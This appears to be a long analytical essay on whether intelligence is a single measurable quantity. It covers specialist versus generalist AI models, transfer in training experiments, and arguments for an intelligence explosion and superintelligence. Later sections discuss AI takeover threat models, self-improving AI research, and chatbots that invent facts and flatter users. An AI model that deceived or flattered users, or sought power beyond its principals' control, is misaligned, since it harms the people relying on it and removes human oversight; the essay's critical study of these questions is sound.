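| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average if all are equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Average in the orderly world | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 | |

When all four outcomes are equally likely, the seen label carries no information about the other two, so every guess gets one of them right on average. In the orderly world, copying the seen label gets an average of 1.8 right.

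The theorems therefore rule out a learner that beats the others over all conceivable problems, and Goldfeder and colleagues can fairly use them against definitions of general intelligence with that scope. But Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the theorems as a reason to expect specialised systems to win in practice. The theorems don't support that, because a specialist also does no better than any other learner when averaged over all conceivable problems. A learner needs an assumption that fits the problems it meets, and one assumption may fit many subjects. For example, copying the label of the most similar known case works wherever similar cases tend to have the same label, whether the cases are molecules or chess positions.

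*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. Most conceivable data are patternless. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Real-world data are usually much more compressible, so a general preference for simple explanations helps with many different problems.

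This preference for simplicity is Occam's razor again, and it has the same weakness as in Legg and Hutter's measure, because how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. The argument also doesn't establish how fast a learner with this preference would improve. It shows that one learner can cover many subjects in a structured world, but a specialist might still be better at each of them.

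### Shared skills and limited capacity

Limited resources are a better reason to expect specialists to beat generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They also cite ecologists who have found that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one.

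This arithmetic assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose instead that each of ten tasks takes 100 units of learning, of which 80 are the same for all ten, such as learning to read English. Ten separate specialists need 1,000 units. A generalist learns the shared part once and needs only 280. A developer who needs only one of the tasks done is still better off with a specialist, which needs only 100. The better choice therefore depends on how many tasks the developer needs done and how much they overlap.

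*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog reply to Kelly and Hoel, objects that the biological trade-offs need not apply to machines. Human brains have to run on little energy, fit through a birth canal and send signals along slow nerve fibres. The reply adds that mental abilities mostly correlate positively in people, which seems hard to explain if improving one usually impairs another.

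The first point is right about those limits, but machines have others, such as their number of parameters and supply of data. The second is weaker than it looks, because abilities could correlate across people even if each brain had to trade them off. Richer people, for example, tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, even though money that any one of them spends on a house can't also go towards a car.

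Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the trade-off directly in language models. They ran 774 training experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters to find out what happens when one model has to learn more languages. This equation fitted the results well:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the model's error in predicting text in one of its languages, K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text in that language. The other letters are constants. The exponent 0.11 is positive, so extra languages compete for the model's capacity, but −0.04 is negative, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also learns others.

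The two effects nearly cancel out. To learn four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training it takes about 3.8 times as much computing as training the original, only about 4% less than training four separate models like the original. It does, however, leave one moderately larger model to store instead of four.

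Longpre and colleagues also found conditions that favour specialists or generalists. The penalty for extra languages shrinks as models get larger, and languages that share a script interfere with each other less than languages that don't. A developer who wants a model for one language gets better results at first by taking a multilingual model and training it further on that language. But a model trained from scratch on that language alone overtakes it after 144 to 283 billion tokens (short pieces of text), depending on the language. General training is therefore most useful when data for the particular task are scarce. These figures may not hold for tasks that differ from one another more than languages do.

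One way tasks interfere during training is through conflicting gradients. A task's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve at that task. If two tasks' gradients point in partly opposite directions, a change that helps with one will harm the other. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports such conflicts between training for chat and training for mathematics. They were much more frequent in some parts of the network than in others, so the paper proposes removing the harmful component of the gradient separately in each part.

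Another remedy is to send different inputs through different parts of the network, which many large models already do. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as evidence for specialisation. They also say that a general system might match a protein specialist if it developed specialised parts. That is a big exception, because such a system would still be one system that does many things.

### Training in one subject and testing in others

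In people, practising one skill does little for unrelated ones. Results for AI models are more mixed and depend heavily on the training method.

Huan, Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it tried problems and got a reward for each correct final answer. The table shows average scores on four tests in each category. "Other reasoning" includes science, coding and planning, and "non-reasoning" includes following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

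| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 in place of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods improved other kinds of reasoning, but imitation more than halved the non-reasoning score, while reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern across more than 20 existing models. They say the pattern arises because reinforcement learning disturbs a model's internal representations less than imitation does. But by one of their measures, the two methods disturbed representations almost equally on non-reasoning tasks (36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for imitation), so their explanation can't be complete.

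The gain in other reasoning also calls for some caution. About two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from a single planning test, on which the original model had scored only 10.7%. Before reinforcement learning, a model can score badly because it doesn't answer in the required form, and learning to do so would look like better planning.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to limit this problem, for instance by continuing each run until scores levelled off. They trained each model on one of six subjects and tested it on all six. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose even when the training was in another subject. Scores in logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables improved mainly with training in those subjects. Yang, Wang and colleagues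 (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found much the same in a smaller model. Its mathematics score rose by 18 to 26 percentage points whichever of four subjects it was trained on. But on a logic test it scored 33% or below after training in mathematics, science or other puzzles, compared with 88% or more after training in logic.

Both teams suggest that the models' original training text already contained a lot of mathematics, and that almost any further training makes the models better at using it. Two other results fit this explanation. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the models did poorly at the games themselves. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat prompts improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. If the explanation is right, these experiments mostly measure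 how easily a model can draw on what it has already learned, and are weaker evidence that training on one subject teaches a model another.

Training on one subject can also worsen a model's performance on another, which is called negative transfer, but this depends on how the training is organised. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Training in the opposite order raised the science score to 40.8%. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together did slightly worse in mathematics than a model trained on that subject alone (80.4% against 82.8%), but better than the single-subject models in science (40.0% against 38.3%) and logic (95.4% against 88.1%).

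Cheng and colleagues likewise found that mixed training matched or beat training in a single subject, at least with six subjects. But pushing for the highest score in one subject can lower scores in others. Concentrating on harder mathematics problems raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its score on an easy coding test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### Contests between specialists and generalists

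Chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, are the usual examples of successful specialists, and Goldfeder and colleagues use both. Chess programs beat people, and AlphaFold beat other methods of predicting protein structure. These victories show how much a specialist can achieve, but showing that a generalist must lose would require comparing the specialist with a general system that had similar data and computing power.

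Competitive programming provides a closer comparison. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI describes turning its general model o1 into a specialist for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The specialist, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which of its many attempts to submit. Its rating on the contest website Codeforces was 2214, up from 1673 for o1. A newer general model, o3, reached 2724 without that procedure. On the IOI problems, o3 scored 396 points and the specialist scored 213. A gold medal required about 360.

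Specialising helped, but the next general model, o3, then beat the specialised model. This shows that a specialist's lead can be short-lived when general models are improving quickly, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment because o3 had much more training. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply, probably rightly, that a specialised o3 would have done better still.

Later results support that reply. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised two of NVIDIA's general models for programming contests. Their system for the 2026 IOI scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The team ran it under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but unofficially and without supervision from the organisers. They believe it is the first AI system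 to beat the top human on a set of IOI problems.

Their tests on the 2025 problems help separate the sources of this success. The table shows scores out of 600. In the last step, the model makes many attempts, submits a selection and uses the results to improve its next attempts.

| Model | Before specialised training | After it | With repeated attempts and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 130 | 291 | 468 |
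| Large model | 273 | 304 | 502 |

The small specialist started well behind the large general model but scored higher after training, while using only about an eighteenth as many parameters at a time. This is a strong practical argument for specialists because small models are much cheaper to run. The large model gained less from specialised training, partly because it was already better and partly because it received less training. Most of its improvement came from repeated attempts.

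When each model was limited to single attempts, the general model GLM 5.2 still beat the large specialist on the 2025 IOI problems, scoring 66% to the specialist's 51%. Both specialists had also learned from solutions written by another general model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The record in 2026 belongs to a specialised system, but that system depended on general models at almost every stage.

The best general models also remain uneven. GLM 5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro 66% to 57% on the IOI problems but lost 66% to 70% on problems from a university programming contest. These gaps may reflect the particular problems, since one contest had only six and the other had 12. The differences between subjects are larger, and by the August 2026 estimates, the best models beat human experts in science but not in fluid intelligence. Physical skills are probably further behind. LeCun said in 2025 that robots still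 could not do what any cat can.

These models are still generalists despite their uneven profiles, just as people are generalists despite being bad at chess. Because of this unevenness, a general model may be the best available system for one task and a poor choice for another. It can also hand a task to a specialist, for instance by running a chess program, so users will often not have to choose between the two.

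### What language models show about general learners

Cosmides and Tooby argued that general-purpose learning could not produce adaptive behaviour without many specialised mechanisms around it. Language models are a partial test of this claim. Developers use much the same methods to teach a model law, chemistry and programming, training it to predict text and then rewarding it for good answers. The models become competent in all three, so a learner evidently doesn't need a separate built-in mechanism for each subject.

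One objection is that people wrote the text a model learns from. A book about edible plants records what many generations learned, sometimes from fatal poisonings, and leaves out many facts that turned out not to matter. If people have specialised mechanisms for noticing what matters, a model that learns from their writing benefits from those mechanisms without having them. It also reads far more than anyone could in a lifetime. So its success doesn't show that our ancestors could have managed with general learning alone.

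The training experiments also support one step in Cosmides and Tooby's reasoning, that the signs of success differ between domains. Cheng and colleagues had to compare mathematical answers with the correct ones, run computer programs to see if they worked, and use a second model to judge answers in science. But they then used all three kinds of reward in a single learning method, which fits Fodor's reply that several goals can share one reasoning system.

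The argument about the explosion of possibilities also partly holds, because a language model needs assumptions that rule out most explanations of its data. Its design supplies some, and the training text supplies many more. A general learning method can therefore still give a model assumptions that are specific to a subject. A model may also develop specialised parts as it learns, much as people do when they learn to read.

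Better evidence would come from systems that learn without human examples. OpenAI reports that o3 learned to check a fast program by writing a slower, more reliable one and comparing their answers, a strategy nobody had programmed into it. But o3 started from human text, which contains plenty of advice on testing programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a cleaner case, because it used one learning method to master chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Even so, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and every game had exact rules, a clear winner and millions of rounds of practice.

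Our ancestors had none of these advantages when they were learning which plants to eat or whom to trust. A single system that learned several unrelated skills like these from its own limited experience would be much stronger evidence against Cosmides and Tooby. Language models already refute the broader claim that no general learner can become competent in many domains, whatever it learns from.

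## What arguments about superintelligence need

Premise 5 is that arguments for superintelligence need a single scale of intelligence. Some do, but others need much less. For example, a machine can be better at chemistry than every chemist without any overall ranking of intelligence. But a forecast that its intelligence will double in a year needs weights for the different subjects, equal units and a true zero.

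### Good and the design of machines

In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing better machines is one of those activities, he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Good doesn't seem to have compared machines and people on a single scale, although that phrase suggests one quantity. In a remark quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he credits machines with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and people with greater imagination.

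Good's argument also requires much less than his definition. It requires only a comparison of designers, because machine design is the one activity that matters to the inference. A machine that was hopeless at law and poetry but better than every engineer at designing machines could start the same process.

The weak step in the argument is from better machines to an intelligence explosion, because knowing that each machine designs a better one does not tell us how large the improvements are. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers a case in which the gains keep shrinking, from 10% in one generation to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would be better than the one before it, but none would ever be 22% better than the starting point.

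### Bostrom's line from mice to Einstein

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. This definition also doesn't require intelligence to be measurable on a single scale. Someone has to decide which domains are of interest, so some cases will be borderline. But a system far ahead of people in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion would come close to meeting the definition on most reasonable lists of domains.

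Some of his other claims need more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote passages from his 2014 book as evidence that he ranks minds on a line. In one, he writes that the best AI of the time was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He is claiming that all reasonable metrics agree on this, so he doesn't need one of them to be the correct one. He also expects AI to reach rough parity with a person, and later with all of humanity. Reasonable metrics could easily disagree about when that happens. If a system programs better than any team of engineers but can't follow a simple story, it may have reached parity years ago on one reasonable metric and still be far behind on another.

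Bostrom follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in saying that, on a scale of intelligence, the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the distance between a mouse and a human. If AI moved up this scale at a steady pace, it would take a long time to get from mouse to village idiot and then pass Einstein almost immediately.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) spaces the same sort of minds differently. On its scale, which it labels as made up, rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, the average human 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved steadily on this scale would take nearly three times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein (140 points) as from a rat to the village idiot (50 points). The two scales put the minds in the same order but lead to opposite conclusions about how much warning people would have.

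In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts that Einstein and the village idiot are closer in intelligence to each other than to a mouse. But he denies that we can infer from this how long engineers will take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Exceptional minds are rare, so we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes everybody has. This seems right, since two brains can have almost identical anatomy even when the difference between them is very hard to engineer.

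Bostrom also wrote equations for the growth of intelligence, I:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. In one version of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures are meaningful only if a unit of intelligence is always the same amount.

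Chalmers recognises that if his own argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Suppose five generations of machines have the scores in the second column below. The other two columns give their scores on rescaled measures.

| Generation | Original score, s | Logarithm of s (base 2) | s ÷ (1 + s) |
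|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

All three measures put the machines in the same order, but progress accelerates on the first, is steady on the second and slows down on the third. Unless there is a reason to prefer one set of units, the shape of the curve reflects the choice of units rather than a fact about the machines.

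### Does the forecast depend on the simplification?

Davis expects Bostrom to reply that treating intelligence as one number is only a simplification. Davis answers that Bostrom's argument depends heavily on this simplification, especially his expectation that AI will move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky co-founded, defended Bostrom in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). MIRI points out that Bostrom offered the equations "for illustration only" and wrote that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space. MIRI replaces the equations with questions about particular abilities. Will an ability such as programming drive its own improvement? If so, will the improvements accelerate or keep stalling, will other abilities keep up, and how fast will all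 this happen?

These are better questions, but Davis still has a point about timing. MIRI compares Bostrom to a Sumerian merchant who notices, soon after the invention of writing, that good ideas lead to more good ideas, and predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise at an accelerating rate. That quantity is very vague, but his prediction is more or less right. He could not have said, though, whether the change would take a century or five thousand years. Bostrom thinks it highly likely that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within a few years at most, and a vague quantity can't support that timeline.

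MIRI's best reply concerns speed, which needs no measure of intelligence. Time has equal units and a true zero, so "a million times faster" has a definite meaning, unlike "a million times more intelligent". Davis writes that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI answers that saving time could be enormously important. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI admits that they might still have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator.

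### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers acknowledges that his original argument needs a way to compare intelligence between systems. He defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His central assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

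He then restates the argument without general intelligence, using two capacities:

- G is a capacity that amplifies itself, because systems with more of it can create systems with more of it still. His example is programming ability.
- H is a capacity that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and a large enough increase in G always produces an increase in H.

Call the human level of G₀, and suppose we can create a system whose level is δ times as high. If every gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G, then after n generations

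$$G_n \ge \delta^n G_0$$

With δ = 1.1, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations, but H can grow more slowly. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, the increase in H takes 73 generations.

This version shows that premise 5 is not true of every argument for superintelligence. Someone who thinks the mind is a bundle of separate abilities can still accept that one of them, programming, amplifies itself and helps with certain others. MIRI finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's.

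The argument from niches can still challenge the link between G and H. Chalmers says that how far capacities go together is a substantive open question. He adds that they need to go together only in some type of system we could build, and that G doesn't have to be linked to H directly, as long as G goes with the ability to create systems that have H. For instance, programming ability may not make a system happy, but it might help the system create happy ones.

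That last step matters if AI scores rise together only because developers work on each ability separately, because a system that was excellent at AI research could then do that work itself. This would help least with abilities that take slow experiments or scarce data to develop.

The other difficulty is measuring G. The link between G and H requires only that levels of each can be ordered, because it says that for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. But proportionate gains in G require a ratio scale, since gains that are proportionate on one scale are not proportionate on its logarithm. Chalmers has replaced a ratio scale for intelligence with one for programming ability. This is progress, because programming has some natural units, such as the hours a system takes to write a given program. But a system that halves its time on one program may not be able to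 halve it on a harder one.

### Thorstad on measuring growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument and mainly disputes the claim that it would grow explosively. But some of his objections are about measurement.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that Chalmers has moved from intelligence to design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Limiting the argument to design ability does not help, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It is also not obvious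 that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, since it is hard to see what "small" could mean without a scale for design ability.

Thorstad also asks what it would mean for intelligence to grow as fast as computer hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He challenges anyone who believes this to say what notion of intelligence makes it true, and why that kind of intelligence would bring great powers.

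Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, and he cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. But his conclusion also depends on the choice of units. In the standard chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should outscore them by about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above by about a hundred to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad's evidence shows that better performance has required enormous amounts of computing, but not whether intelligence has grown slowly or quickly.

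### Humans and chimpanzees

Some defenders of superintelligence agree that intelligence has many dimensions. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting, among other skills. Every professional centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so it makes sense to call them better centre fielders. He expects machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another.

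A reader replied that we know which skills make up centre field but may not know which make up intelligence. This makes it hard to establish that a machine has passed us in everything, but is less of a problem for the claim that it has passed us in everything on a particular list. Felten's example shows that "smarter than humans" can have a meaning, which Kelly denied, but it gives no reason to think that anybody will build a machine smarter than humans.

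Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bolder comparison in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "No", cite Davis's paper as an example of the criticism, and agree that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that AI could get similarly far ahead of humans.

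This is a better reply to premise 5 than Felten's example, because humans do not lead chimpanzees in everything. Chimpanzees are stronger, and Ayumu may still be better than anyone at the hardest version of his number task. Yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. A large lead in some abilities can evidently be decisive without a lead in all of them.

The comparison is a poorer guide to what AI will do, because it is unclear how much of the gap comes from individual brains. In a 2009 essay also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, which made complex societies and technology possible. But people had brains about as large as ours for more than 100,000 years before anybody farmed, and the toddlers in Herrmann's study were no better than chimpanzees at physical tasks. Much of the human advantage depends on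 what people learn from one another and pass on.

People and AI systems both learn from the written record of human culture, so that record alone can't put AI as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees. AI would need some further advantage. The candidates in Bostrom's book include faster hardware, memories that systems can share, and the ability to copy a system exactly. A company can't copy its best human researcher, but it could run thousands of copies of its best AI one.

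Davis doubts that more intelligence must bring more power. Bostrom says that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power, but Davis points out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. MIRI replies that machines could have far bigger advantages than one mammal has over another, including a speed advantage of at least a millionfold. That is a good reason not to rely on the elephant comparison. But a machine's power also depends on what it can do with its hardware advantage and who is trying to stop it. People build and test machines and decide when to release them, which chimpanzees did not do with humans.

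### What fails and what survives

Without a single quantity of intelligence, three kinds of argument fail:

- Extrapolating one curve. A line through mouse, village idiot and Einstein cannot predict when AI will reach the next point, because nobody has measured the distances. Extrapolation is risky even with a quantity that is easy to count. Thorstad describes a 1960 model of world population that fitted a period of accelerating growth and gave an infinite population by 2026.
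- Fixed ratios of smartness. Thorstad reports that Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum target for an intelligence explosion at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. There is no agreed measure on which this is a definite amount.
- Inferring every ability from one. Bostrom himself rejects this. If a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might have special methods for intelligence tests and little else.

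Other claims about superintelligence don't require intelligence to be one quantity. A machine can exceed people at each task that matters, and we can say so without combining the tasks into a score. It can also exceed them at only a few tasks, if those tasks decide who gets what they want. Chalmers's argument from a self-amplifying capacity doesn't require a single quantity either, though it does require that the capacity amplify itself and be linked to other capacities.

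The claim about a few decisive tasks is the hardest for the argument from niches to answer, because the claim accepts that machines will be specialised. MIRI, for example, says that a self-improving AI would tend to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering is useful for a much wider range of goals. But anyone who makes the claim still has to say which tasks are decisive and why a weakness elsewhere wouldn't matter. For example, a system that could plan a military campaign but believed every false report would be easy to defeat.

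### Savant systems

Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses "savant system" for a system that is far better than people at some things and much worse at others. Her main examples are chatbots based on large language models. They can draw on much of the internet to answer a question and write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invent facts and tell users what they want to hear. She uses "hyperintelligence" for both savant systems and superintelligence.

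She argues against the idea that AI must become like a normal human before it can become superintelligent. She thinks AI will probably never match the human profile, because developers would have to make it worse at the things it already does best. Somebody waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning could therefore miss a superhuman one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but add that her argument alone doesn't refute a linear scale. AI might still have to pass the human level of intelligence on its way to superintelligence, just as a hiker must pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit, whichever path the hiker takes. They reject the linear scale because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

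Schneider finished her paper in January 2025, so her list of AI's weaknesses is out of date in places, though AI's abilities are still uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. If they are right, AI might never meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but a savant system could still be dangerous if its strengths were in areas where it could do harm.

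OpenAI's safety framework, for example, rates each kind of dangerous ability separately, so a model could reach the highest level, "Critical", in cybersecurity alone. Assigning that rating doesn't require measuring general intelligence, and the rating would not be evidence that the model was equally capable in biology or persuasion. But an attack on a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not the attacker has other abilities.

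### Automating AI research

The narrowest argument for rapid progress concerns AI research alone. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, companies could run many of them to build better systems, which would then do the research even better. This is Good's argument with AI research in place of machine design. MIRI says the key question is which breakthroughs must come before important computer science tasks can be automated. For example, a system might do this work without being able to see, and then solve computer vision on its own.

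We don't need a scale of intelligence here, because we can measure how long a given advance takes. If automated researchers make an advance in one year that would have taken human researchers two, the pace has doubled. The serious objections are about whether the pace would keep rising. According to Thorstad, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its rate of progress only by spending far more on research. To keep the pace rising, automated researchers would have to improve or multiply faster than the remaining problems got harder.

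Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. More generally, if a share p of the original time disappears, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

An AI system could therefore do a large share of a company's research without doubling the pace of that research. If it instantly did work that used to fill a quarter of the researchers' time, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace, it would have to eliminate half of the original time.

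The real effect could be smaller, because people would have to check the system's work. It could also be larger, if the system helped with the rest of the research or let researchers run experiments they wouldn't otherwise have time for.
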